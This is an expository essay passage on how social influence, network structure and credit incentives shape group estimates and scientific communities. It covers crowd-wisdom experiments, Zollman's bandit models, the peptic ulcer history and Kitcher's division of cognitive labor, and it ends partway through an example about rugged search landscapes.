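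Becker, Brackbill and Centola argue that the Zurich groups were too small to show the effect. From simulations using the Zurich data, they estimate that experiments with groups of 12 would miss a real improvement more than half the time, while those with groups of 40 would detect it more than 80 per cent of the time. The Zurich result is therefore only weak evidence against a benefit from influence, though it doesn't support one either.

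The effect also depends on whether the group's answer is the mean or the median, especially when estimates are skewed. Suppose the truth is 500 and five people guess 200, 250, 300, 400 and 1,100. The mean is 450 and the median 300. If everyone moves halfway to the mean, the mean doesn't change, but the median rises to 375 and its error falls from 200 to 125. The median improves without anyone adding new knowledge, because the mean happened to be closer to the truth. In Zurich, too, students who saw the group's average saw a number far above most guesses and usually above the truth. For the number of murders in Switzerland, the average first guess was 838, the median was 170 and the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues think the high average pulled the low guesses up towards the truth, which explains the slight fall in the group's error. On questions where people tend to guess too high,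 the same pull would take the median further from the truth.

Whether groups do better with centralised or equal influence can depend on how skewed their first estimates are. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with more centralised influence when the first estimates included some extremely high ones, and with more equal influence when they did not. The paper's explanation is that a few wild guesses can ruin a simple average, while a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to be one of the people who made them.

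Whether centralised groups do better depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess exactly right and a tenth guesses 10,000. The simple average is 1,090, which is off by 990. If the group is centralised by giving one random person an extra third of the influence, its estimate is 760 nine times in ten and 4,060 one time in ten. The centralised group is therefore usually more accurate than the simple average, but its average error is still 990.

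If chance alone decides who is influential, unequal influence can never reduce the average size of the error. Putting each person at the centre in turn and averaging the results gives the simple mean, and the error of an average is never larger than the average error. Almaatouq and colleagues define success in their model as being closer more often, and acknowledge that other measures can give different answers. In the experiments, however, they found that the size of the error also fell when estimates were heavily skewed. Random influence alone cannot explain this. Perhaps the people with the wildest guesses revised them most.

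Even when discussion improves the pooled answer, it can make the spread of opinions a worse guide to the group's error. In the groups with four contacts, the spread fell from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations while the mean's error fell only from 0.70 to 0.62, so the error started out smaller than the spread and ended up larger. As in Zurich, anyone who used the range of opinion as a margin of error would have been wrong more often after the discussion than before it.

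### Seeing the crowd before forming a view

In both experiments people wrote down an answer before they saw anyone else's, but online they often see the crowd's opinion first. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, collected more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions, on subjects from the ages of buildings to the prices of household goods. Some participants answered alone. Others first saw the crowd's running answer, the three latest answers, or three answers from the most confident people. Crowds that saw the running answer did worse than crowds whose members answered alone. Showing three individual answers of either kind made little difference. A running answer may do more harm because it looks like the verdict of many people and because later participants all see a similar one.

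Early opinions can then shape later ones. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download those they liked. Some chose without any information about other people. The rest were split into eight "worlds", which all started with no downloads, and saw only how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

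In every world, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose alone, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of downloads. The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who chose alone, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. A visitor to one world could not have seen that other songs succeeded elsewhere, so the hit would have looked like the song that people preferred.

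This was not a cascade in the strict sense, because visitors could listen to the songs and judge for themselves, and quality still had some influence. But false information can spread in the same way. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Musical taste has no correct answer, and a website's visitors differ from a panel of experts. Ratings of comments show a similar effect, but high and low ratings influence later voters differently. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the researchers randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, which let them compare how readers judged similar comments with different scores. Readers corrected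 ratings that were artificially low but not those that were artificially high. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library, an artificial positive rating made further positive votes 32 per cent more likely and raised the final score by 25 per cent on average. So even if early votes err equally often in both directions, the final scores will tend to be too high, and the errors of later voters will not cancel that out.

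### Sharing evidence with the like-minded

*Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people could avoid these problems by exchanging evidence instead of conclusions. It uses a computer model of 100 agents who want to know which of two claims is true. Each agent starts with one piece of evidence of known reliability, right about 59 per cent of the time on average. The agents meet in pairs and pass on the most reliable pieces of evidence they have. They never count the same piece twice, and they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

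The researchers varied how many pieces of evidence an agent could pass on at a meeting and how strongly agents preferred to meet others who agreed with them. The group did best when agents could share a lot and met at random, because nearly all the evidence then reached everyone. It did worst when agents could share a lot but mostly met others who agreed with them. When agents could share only a little, the group did moderately well regardless of who met whom.

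The worst case can arise when an agent's first piece of evidence misleads her, so that she gives the true claim a 41 per cent chance. At the strongest preference for similar partners, she is about seven times as likely to meet someone who shares her view as someone at 59 per cent. If she hears four more pieces of the same reliability that also favour the false claim, her confidence in the true one falls to 14 per cent. She passes on evidence in proportion to her belief, so most of what she tells the next agent will also favour the false claim. Once one camp is at 10 per cent and the other at 90, she is about ten million times as likely to meet a particular member of her own camp as a particular member of the other. The two camps then practically stop meeting, although nobody has lied or refused to listen.

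When agents can exchange only a few pieces of evidence at a time, their beliefs harden more slowly, so evidence from the other side has more time to reach them. The agents who started with misleading evidence benefit most, because they have the most to learn from the others.

An agent in Stein and colleagues' model takes each piece of evidence at face value and ignores that her partner selected it according to his own beliefs. A fully rational agent would allow for what her partner might have left out, so these agents are not quite the perfect processors of information that Stein and colleagues describe. The result still shows that honest people who handle each piece of evidence correctly can end up in opposing camps.

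Even in the worst case, sharing evidence usually helped the group, but much less than it could have. Averaged over all settings, being able to exchange more evidence helped, but less than meeting mainly like-minded people hurt. The pattern was weaker when the evidence was more reliable. The case for limiting how much people share therefore applies only where they mostly talk to people who already agree with them. Where it is possible to change whom people talk to, the model's results support doing that and letting them share as much as they like.

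The 100 agents can only share the evidence they were given at the start. Scientists can run new experiments, which might eventually correct a false consensus, but their beliefs also affect which experiments they run.

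## How research communities can settle too early on the wrong theory

Farmers who publish the results of their seed trials can escape an information cascade as long as somebody keeps running trials, because each new trial adds to what everyone knows. But if farmers can learn about a seed only by planting it, and they all give it up, nobody produces the evidence that could change their minds. Researchers can lose a better theory in the same way, even if they report every result honestly and reason correctly about the results they have.

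### When the evidence depends on what people try

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a bandit model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. In the model, medical researchers have an old treatment whose success rate they know and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher assigns a probability to the new treatment being better. In every round, she uses whichever treatment she currently thinks is better, observes how her patients do, and hears the results of the researchers she is connected to. She then updates her probability by Bayes' rule. Because everyone already knows how well the old treatment works, only patients who receive the new one provide information.

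Zollman gives an example with four researchers, A, B, C and D, who choose between an old treatment and a new one. The new treatment is better, and each experiment on it has a 60 per cent chance of an encouraging result. If it were worse, the chance would be 40 per cent. C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so they try it, while A and B stay with the old one. Both experiments on the new treatment go badly, which has a 16 per cent chance of happening (0.4 × 0.4). Each discouraging result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

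| Researcher | Belief at the start | After hearing both results | After hearing only from neighbours in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 25% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 39% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If everyone hears both results, even D falls below 50 per cent. All four now use the old treatment, and since they learn nothing new from it, they never go back.

In the last column, the four stand in a line, in the order C, A, B, D, and hear only from the people next to them. D doesn't hear about C's failure, so she is still 56 per cent confident and tries again. If her next two experiments succeed, her confidence rises to 74 per cent and B's to 59 per cent. B then starts using the new treatment too, and A begins to hear about it from B. But if D went on hearing only her own results, she would eventually give up in two cases out of three.

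Although a community in this model can permanently reject a better new treatment, it cannot permanently adopt a worse one, because the researchers who use it keep collecting evidence against it until they stop using it.

### How often a community gives up

Suppose the new treatment is better and one researcher is 90 per cent confident of that, so her odds against it are 1 to 9. Encouraging results lower those odds and discouraging ones raise them, and on average they stay the same. (In the example, the factor is 2/3 with probability 0.6 and 3/2 with probability 0.4, which averages 1.) She gives up when the odds against the treatment pass 1 to 1. If that happened in more than one case in nine, her average odds would be higher than 1/9. So a researcher who starts with confidence p, above one half, gives up with a probability of at most

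(1 − p)/p

When each result carries only a little information, the true figure is close to this limit.

If everyone hears every result, the community abandons the new treatment when its most optimistic member gives up on it. In Zollman's simulations, starting beliefs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)/p over the possible beliefs p of the most optimistic of n researchers gives about 1/(n − 1), so a group of ten should abandon the better treatment about 11 per cent of the time.

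Ten researchers who never communicated would do much worse individually. Half would start out too pessimistic to try the new treatment, and many of the others would have bad luck, so each would have only about a 31 per cent chance of ending up using it. But their bad luck would be independent, so the chance that at least one kept using it would be about 97 per cent. The community needs some researchers to miss the early bad news and the rest to hear from them later.

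### Cycles, wheels and complete networks

Zollman compared three networks of researchers. In a cycle, researchers stand in a circle and hear only from the two people beside them. A wheel is a cycle in which one person is also connected to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. In his simulations, the new treatment works for 50.1 per cent of patients and the old one for 50 per cent, and each researcher treats 1,000 patients a round. He ran 10,000 simulations of each network and counted a run as a success if everyone became more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new treatment was better.

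The cycle succeeded most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten researchers, the success rate was about 97 per cent on the cycle and 89 per cent on the complete network. The 89 per cent figure matches the calculation above for full sharing.

The researchers fail this often because the treatments are hard to tell apart. In a batch of 1,000 patients, the new treatment should produce one more recovery than the old one, but chance alone typically shifts the number of recoveries by about 16. As a result, 46 per cent of batches wrongly favour the old treatment. An undecided researcher would need results from more than a million patients, on average, to become 99.99 per cent sure that the new treatment is better.

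Bala and Goyal had shown that an infinitely long line of such researchers is certain to find the better option, provided their starting beliefs meet some mild conditions. That certainty disappears if everyone can also see the results of a small "royal family". The family has a special position, like the hub in Golub and Jackson's model of repeated averaging, but a group can settle on the wrong option even when everyone has equal influence. A complete network, where influence is equal, does very well in Golub and Jackson's model. In Zollman's, it does worse than the wheel because everyone can abandon the same treatment at the same time.

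Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six researchers. Among those with six, the best predictor of success was having few links, and how unevenly the links were spread among researchers made no difference. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched treatments in the complete network, where everyone was linked to everyone else, as in the most reliable one. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, the chance that nobody would use it in the next round was almost three times as high in the complete network.

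Accurate results also spread more slowly in a sparse network. The fastest networks were complete or nearly complete, and small gains in reliability sometimes required much more time. Zollman thought a community should prefer isolation when accuracy matters most, and close contact when it needs an answer quickly or its first guesses are probably close to the truth.

### Peptic ulcers

In 2010 Zollman illustrated the model with the history of peptic ulcers. Since the nineteenth century, doctors had suspected both bacteria and stomach acid of causing ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, most of whom had stomach complaints. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting *Helicobacter pylori*. Research concentrated on acid for about thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered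 that this bacterium was the main cause of ulcers, work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. In Zollman's account, each researcher had good reason to believe Palmer, but the study was "too influential". If fewer people had read it or found it convincing, some might have continued to look for bacteria.

This account now looks doubtful. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) examined how much research on the bacterial theory there was before Palmer's work. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and analysed 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, whereas 145 mentioned acid. Most researchers seem to have dropped the bacterial theory well before Palmer published anything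 against it.

Researchers had other reasons to drop the bacterial theory of ulcers. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and other researchers could not replicate their findings. One influential version of the theory located the infection in the mouth and recommended removing its sources surgically, which proved dangerous and impractical. Meanwhile, surgeons had some success treating ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and a rise in ulcers among soldiers during the Second World War drew attention to stress. Many researchers thought ulcers had several causes, so unlike the researchers in the model, they were not choosing between two theories.

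The search covered only one database and one language, and relied on subject labels that software had assigned to many of the articles. Radomski and colleagues also had too little citation data to measure how far Palmer's study had spread. But four articles out of 162 is so few that Palmer's study can hardly have been the main reason for the theory's decline. The failed replications might have discouraged people in the way the model describes, but nobody has shown that this happened because too many people heard about them.

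Radomski and colleagues add that it may be hard to find a better historical example. When misleading results circulate widely, some researchers usually remain unconvinced, and a controversy follows. Wide circulation also exposes a study to more critics. Freedberg and Barron had already warned, in a paper Palmer cited, that his kind of stain was unsuitable. In Zollman's model, results can be misleading by chance but never faulty, so having more readers cannot help anyone find a mistake.

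### Stubborn researchers

Zollman's 2010 paper also has a version of the model in which researchers do not know either treatment's success rate. Each starts with an opinion that works like a record of past patients. Suppose two doctors both expect a treatment to succeed 75 per cent of the time, but one is as confident as if she had seen 3 successes in 4 patients, and the other as if she had seen 3,000 in 4,000. Both then observe 500 successes in 1,000 new patients. The first doctor's estimate falls to about 50 per cent, and the second's only to 70 per cent.

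When starting opinions were weak, groups again did best in the cycle and worst in the complete network. When opinions were very strong, the order reversed. Stubborn researchers keep using the treatment they favour after a run of bad results, so both treatments get a long trial even if everyone sees everyone else's results. The complete network then works best because it gives these researchers the most evidence, which they need to change their minds.

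In the cycle, stubborn researchers received too little evidence, and many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. They might have agreed eventually, but a community that takes so long has failed for most purposes. Limited communication or stubbornness alone can keep a better treatment in use long enough for researchers to find out that it is better, but together they can keep a worse one in use almost indefinitely. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for researchers to test each one and ends once they know which is better.

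### Easy problems and hard ones

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with different parameter values and found that the advantage of sparse networks usually disappeared. The table shows the results for ten researchers who each treat 1,000 patients a round.

| Success rate of the new treatment | Batches that point the wrong way | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
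|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 25% | under 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | none |

A sparse network helps protect a community from being misled by a run of unlucky results. Such runs are rare when one batch of results is usually enough to show which treatment is better. In that case, a sparse network such as the cycle still takes much longer to reach agreement but adds little accuracy.

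Large groups also gained little from having fewer connections. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment 99.12 per cent of the time and the cycle 100 per cent of the time. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues attribute this to the amount of evidence a large group collects. The spread of starting beliefs also matters, because a hundred people with random beliefs almost always include somebody who is nearly certain that the new treatment is better. Real researchers may not be so varied. If ten of them all started 60 per cent confident, perhaps because they had the same teacher, a complete network would miss the better treatment about half the time, compared with 11 per cent of the time when starting beliefs are random.

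The sparse network's advantage is largest when the treatments are nearly equal, and choosing the wrong one then means only one fewer recovery per thousand patients. But researchers can also settle on the wrong treatment when the difference is large, if evidence arrives slowly. In the example with four researchers, an encouraging result was one and a half times as likely if the new treatment was better, and they still abandoned it after two experiments. Rosenstock and colleagues likewise found that sparse networks helped more when each researcher had fewer patients per round. A small field with slow, noisy experiments could therefore make a serious mistake of this kind.

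Limiting communication may be a poor remedy even in such a field, since it withholds evidence from people who already have too little. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead keep testing both theories even when one looks less promising, or demand more data before accepting or rejecting a theory.

Changing the model's structure can affect its results as much as changing its parameter values. Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed how the model represents a theory's success, how scientists interact, and how they choose which theory to pursue. They found that the effect of connectedness depended strongly on the conditions. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* argues that simulations like these should not be treated as informative about real science until they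 have passed such tests. Zollman (2025) now describes the relationship between network structure and belief as quite complex.

The need for transient diversity has held up, although the general advice that scientists should hear less about one another's results has not held up well. Rosenstock and colleagues say that transient diversity is needed in all the models they discuss. If people can learn an option's merits only by trying it, somebody has to keep trying it until the evidence is good enough.

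### Other ways to keep both options in use

Limited communication is one of several things that can keep researchers from abandoning an option too soon. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman studied researchers who sometimes try the option that looks worse. The experimenting scientists in Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' example do this too, but Kummerfeld and Zollman's researchers keep experimenting at a fixed rate. In groups of eight that experimented little, the cycle did better, as in Zollman's original model. When they experimented more, the complete network did better, because someone was always testing each option and there was no reason to limit who saw the results.

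Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model with researchers who experimented 5 or 35 per cent of the time. Both effects shrank as the better option became easier to recognise. The higher rate also has a drawback, since researchers must choose what looks like the worse option more than a third of the time. Each researcher would prefer her colleagues to do this, because she learns as much from their experiments as from her own. Scientists may therefore experiment too little if left to decide for themselves.

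*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews several models in which variety comes from apparent faults in people's reasoning or behaviour. In a model by Gabriel and O'Connor, researchers are more likely to take account of evidence that fits what they already believe. Groups with a mild form of this bias did better than groups with none. The example with four researchers shows why, since D would have continued with the new treatment if she had dismissed C's discouraging result. But somebody who never changes her mind can keep the group from ever agreeing, so the bias has to be weak enough for good evidence to overcome it eventually.

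Distrust between groups can also help. Fazelpour and Steel modelled a community of two groups whose members give less weight to results from the other group. Moderate distrust improved learning, because bad luck in one group did not immediately discourage the other. Very strong distrust made learning worse, since so little evidence passed between the groups that they were unlikely to agree in the time available.

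The effect of distrust depends on what it is based on. O'Connor and Weatherall modelled researchers who distrust anyone whose beliefs differ from their own, and found that this harmed learning and could divide the community permanently. Two such researchers listen to each other less the further their opinions move apart, much as the agents in Stein and colleagues' simulations stopped meeting once their beliefs had hardened. If distrust depends on group membership instead, people who disagree may still belong to the same group and listen to each other.

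Wu considered a community in which a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised group, while the marginalised group listens to everyone. Members of the marginalised group reached true beliefs more often than people in a community where everyone listened to everyone else. The dominant group had less evidence, so its members spent longer testing options that looked unpromising, and the marginalised group learned from those tests as well as its own. Wu found a similar pattern when a small group of industry scientists read everyone's research but published none of their own. In both cases, the group that heard everything benefited because others were less informed, so neither result is a reason to ignore colleagues or keep secrets from them.

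Wu and O'Connor point out that changes that make a community more likely to reach the better consensus generally also make it take longer to get there. They mention laboratory experiments in which less connected groups did better, and one in which such groups did worse, but the groups in these experiments were searching among many possible solutions rather than choosing between two treatments.

Conformity usually has the opposite effect to these sources of variety. Weatherall and O'Connor found that it generally harms learning in bandit models where everyone belongs to one community. A researcher who likes to do what her colleagues do may abandon the new treatment while her own evidence still favours it. Her colleagues then lose the results she would have produced, although nothing has made the treatment look worse. A stubborn researcher also departs from her evidence, but she keeps producing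 information about an option that others have left.

Conformity does less damage when people conform to different groups. In another version of Fazelpour and Steel's model, each person belongs to one of two groups and conforms only to its members. With mild conformity, communities that mixed the two groups learned better than communities with only one, because outsiders weakened the pressure to agree.

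### Confident colleagues and rival theories

Researchers in Zollman's model give a result the same weight whoever reports it. Real researchers also notice how confident a colleague seems. Bontemps and Banerjee (2026), in *Learning Whom to Trust*, built this into a bandit model (this Banerjee is not the economist who wrote about restaurants). Their agents choose between two options, see one another's choices and results, and give more weight to those of confident colleagues. An agent is more confident when she strongly prefers one option and decides quickly. The agents don't check how often a confident colleague has been right.

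When agents paid little attention to one another, they learned slowly and often stayed undecided. With moderate attention, they corrected mistakes faster and usually agreed on the better option. When they paid close attention, a few confident early mistakes could lead them all to settle on the worse option, even if they all started out neutral.

Bontemps and Banerjee calculated the threshold above which the influence of other people's choices magnifies a small early lean towards one option. Suppose that influence is 10 per cent above the threshold. Leaving aside what agents learn from results, a small lean shared by everyone grows by about 10 per cent a round. If the agents form two communities, each giving a share Γ of its attention to the other, any difference between the communities is multiplied each round by about 1.1 × (1 − 2Γ). With Γ at 0.1, the difference shrinks by about 12 per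 cent a round, so the communities drift towards the same answer, right or wrong. With Γ at 0.02, it grows by about 6 per cent a round, and they can go on disagreeing. These figures describe only the early rounds, and Bontemps and Banerjee used simulations to investigate where communities end up.

In those simulations, giving more weight to confident colleagues made a wrong consensus more common, but letting an agent's confidence affect how she learned from her own results made it less common. The harm thus came from treating confidence as a sign of reliability when it was not one. A community whose most confident members were also its most accurate might benefit from giving them more weight.

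*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) examines what happens when people can keep two theories in mind. Its "pluralist" agents have a set of predictions for each theory and a separate degree of support for the theory itself. "Monist" agents have a single set of predictions, which they adjust as evidence comes in. The example is a simplified version of the eighteenth-century dispute over burning. On the phlogiston theory, a burning substance releases something and should become lighter, while on the oxygen theory it takes something in and should become heavier.

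In one simulation, eight agents measured how much gas a burning substance absorbed and another eight measured how its weight changed. The phlogiston and oxygen theories made the same prediction about the gas, so only the second group had evidence that could decide between them. When the agents told each other only what each theory predicted, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the weight group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

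In this simulation, unlike in a bandit model, what agents observe does not depend on which theory they prefer, so nobody can lose a theory by ceasing to test it. The setup also favours sharing support, because the group with decisive evidence is right. If its measurements had been misleading, the same messages would have spread the error. Still, the simulation shows how researchers can exchange a lot of information and fail to learn why their colleagues prefer another theory. In another simulation, the evidence changed from supporting phlogiston to supporting oxygen. Pluralist agents became less certain for a while and then switched theories, while monist agents adjusted their predictions but had no rival theory to switch to.

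## Dividing researchers among rival approaches

If scientists all work on the theory that the evidence favours, they will all switch together when the evidence starts to favour another. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that the phlogiston theory had a probability of 51 per cent until noon on 23 April 1787, when Antoine Lavoisier performed an experiment that lowered it to 49 per cent and made his own theory more likely. If chemists always worked on the more likely theory, they would all switch to Lavoisier's as soon as they heard the result. Each chemist would have responded sensibly to the evidence, but almost nobody would be working on the other theory, even though it was nearly as likely to be true.

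Kitcher argues that a community may do best when some of its members pursue the less promising option. One of his examples is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, after geophysicists had apparently shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. Geologists later accepted that the continents move.

A chemist can work on a theory she thinks is probably false, but Kitcher points out that she has no reason to if she only wants true beliefs for herself. To have a reason, she must also care what chemists discover as a group.

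### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose ten chemists want to know the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If n of them use method A, A gives the answer with probability 0.8n/(n + 2). If n use method B, the probability is 0.5n/(n + 2). The methods succeed or fail independently. A is better than B for any given number of chemists, but with either method, each extra chemist raises the probability by less than the one before.

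| Using A | Using B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 67% | 0% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 1 | 65% | 17% | 71.2% |
| 8 | 2 | 64% | 25% | 73.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 62% | 30% | 73.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 60% | 33% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 57% | 36% | 72.4% |

The tenth person on A adds only about one percentage point to its chance of success, but would give B a 17 per cent chance if she moved. The best split is seven people on A and three on B. Most of the gain comes from the first person who leaves A, and any split from eight and two to five and five is almost as good.

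This gain depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If B could succeed only when A did, perhaps because both needed the same pure sample, splitting the chemists seven and three would lower the chance of success from 67 to 62 per cent.

Kitcher simplifies the mathematics by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed. In one version, n people using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where p is the most the method could achieve with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. A community of N should then divide itself if

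ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

Suppose the two methods could achieve 60 and 30 per cent, and k is 0.1. The left side is then 0.69, so dividing the researchers is better once there are more than about seven of them. A community of 20 should put 13 or 14 on the better method, but a community of five should put everyone on it.

### Competing for credit

Selfish chemists might choose method B without being asked. Suppose each successful method earns a prize, and everyone using that method is equally likely to win it. A chemist's chance of a prize is then her method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. If all ten use A, each has a 6.7 per cent chance. The first to move to B would have a 16.7 per cent chance, because she would be the only one using it.

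With seven researchers on A and three on B, each researcher's chance is 8.9 per cent on A and 10 per cent on B. Moving from A to B would lower a researcher's chance to 8.3 per cent, and moving from B to A would lower it to 8 per cent, so nobody moves. This is the only stable split, and it is also the best one for the community.

Kitcher makes a similar argument about theories. Scientists who want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory will divide roughly in proportion to the theories' probabilities, provided each theory starts with enough people to develop it. After Lavoisier's experiment, about 51 in every 100 chemists would work on his theory and 49 on the phlogiston theory.

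Science often follows the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and anyone who makes it later gets little or nothing. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule divides researchers efficiently when a second success would bring society little extra benefit. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains that the rule still leads some people to choose the weaker approach, but sends more to the stronger one than a scheme that rewarded every approach for its expected value. The same happens with the ten chemists. If there is only one prize, and a coin toss decides which method gets it when both succeed, the stable split becomes eight and two. That gives a 73.0 per cent chance of success, slightly below the best possible.

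Credit doesn't always work this well, because a chemist who wants a prize considers her share of it rather than how much she adds to the community's chance of success. Suppose one person could raise B's chance of success to 30 per cent, and further people would add nothing. The best split would be nine people on A and one on B, which would give the community a 75.8 per cent chance of success. But with a prize for each method, two more people would join B to share the credit, and the community's chance would fall to 73.6 per cent.

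The opposite failure occurs when an approach needs many people before it has much chance. In Kitcher's model of this case, the chance of success rises slowly as the first people join, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose there are 100 chemists, and each method needs 20 of them to reach its highest chance of success, which is 60 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. If everyone uses A, each chemist has a 0.6 per cent chance of the prize. By Kitcher's formula, one person working alone on B would have only a 0.2 per cent chance, so nobody switches.

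If a laboratory of four moved to B together, each member would have a 0.8 per cent chance. Others would follow, until about 67 used A and 33 used B. Since Kitcher assumes that only one method can work, the community's chance of success would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. He concludes that laboratory heads who can decide for their staff may make a community more flexible.

### What researchers know about one another

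Kitcher's chemists know how many people use each method and how promising each method is. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested what happens when scientists know less. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects. The projects had the same maximum chance of success and the same reward, but one needed more people. Each scientist earned credit for what she added to her project's chance of success.

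When all the scientists could see what the others were doing, they divided themselves well between the projects. Muldoon and Weisberg then let each scientist see only nearby colleagues. Most chose the easier project when they could see fewer than about 190 of the others, and all of them did when they could see fewer than about 60. Each scientist acted as if the colleagues she couldn't see did not exist, so she thought the easier project still needed her.

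This is a harsh test, because real scientists know they have colleagues they have never met. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that scientists rarely know the size of their field and mostly talk to people who do similar work. Such limited contact would also distort their choices, though not necessarily towards the easier project. A scientist who mostly sees people on her own project might think it is more crowded than it is, and leave.

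In other simulations, the scientists disagreed about how difficult the projects were. Their disagreement misallocated between 1 and 12 per cent of the 500 scientists, and about 17 per cent in a population of 50. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real scientists could agree on a project's chance of success. They argue that this chance can't be an objective fact about the project, because a project either rests on correct assumptions or doesn't. Phlogiston chemists, for example, never had a chance of finding the real principles of chemical reactions. The probabilities are therefore bets, and people with similar evidence may bet differently.

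Kitcher also assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. But Romero points out that scientists can get credit for publishing a result before anyone has repeated the experiment. He cites a project that could replicate only about 39 per cent of the published psychology findings it tested, and a report that scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen could replicate only 11 per cent of 53 landmark cancer studies. The priority rule gives little credit for repeating someone else's work, so it may spread researchers across new projects but leave too few to check the results.

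In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens later examined how the priority rule can leave far too many researchers on one programme. Researchers may also crowd together because they are reluctant to take risks. In *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (2013), Weisberg found that rewarding risky research had a small but significant effect on a community's progress. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) argues that funders and universities can also directly influence the division of researchers, though it notes practical difficulties in moving scientists from one method to another.

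### Followers and mavericks

Researchers often have no list of methods to choose from and must find approaches as they go. Weisberg and Muldoon modelled this in 2009 as a search over a landscape. Each point is a possible approach, points close together are similar approaches, and a point's height is how much scientists would learn by using that approach. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, his description of the project, Weisberg explains that the scientists must learn the landscape's shape by exploring it.

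Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 model placed research approaches on a flat landscape with two hills, which represented the more valuable approaches. Scientists could see only the approaches next to their own. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, while "mavericks" avoided them. In the simulations, mavericks explored much more of the hills than followers did, and adding a few mavericks to a population of followers helped the followers make progress. Weisberg and Muldoon suggested that a mixed community might be best in practice, because maverick research may cost more.

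Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson re-examined the model in 2015 and found errors behind these conclusions. The followers had done badly partly because of a mistake in the program that moved them. Alexander and colleagues also showed that deliberately seeking new approaches is not always the best way to search. They added that if mavericks outperform followers anyway, the simulations give no reason to have both. Weisberg and Muldoon's argument for a mixture depended on the cost of maverick research, which their model did not include.

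Johanna Thoma objected in the same year that mavericks had looked best because the model's scientists could see and reach only neighbouring approaches. In her own model, scientists could learn about more distant work and move further in one step. Communities then did better with a mix of people who looked for new areas and people who worked near existing results. This benefit disappeared if scientists knew too little about work unlike their own or were too inflexible about changing topics.

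### Rugged landscapes

Two smooth hills are fairly easy to search. Many real problems have more peaks because the value of one choice depends on others. Suppose a baker is deciding whether to use a new flour, a longer rise, and a hotter oven. She can score each loaf exactly.

| Changes to the recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| New flour | 45 |
| Longer rise | 60 |
| Hotter oven | 50 |
| New flour and longer rise | 55 |
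| New flour and hotter oven | 70 |
| Longer rise and hotter oven | 30 |
| All three | 90 |

If she makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements, she may try the longer rise first and reach 60. Any further single change then makes the bread worse, so she stops. If she starts with the hotter oven, she gets only 50, but adding the new flour brings her to 70, and adding the longer rise brings her to 90.

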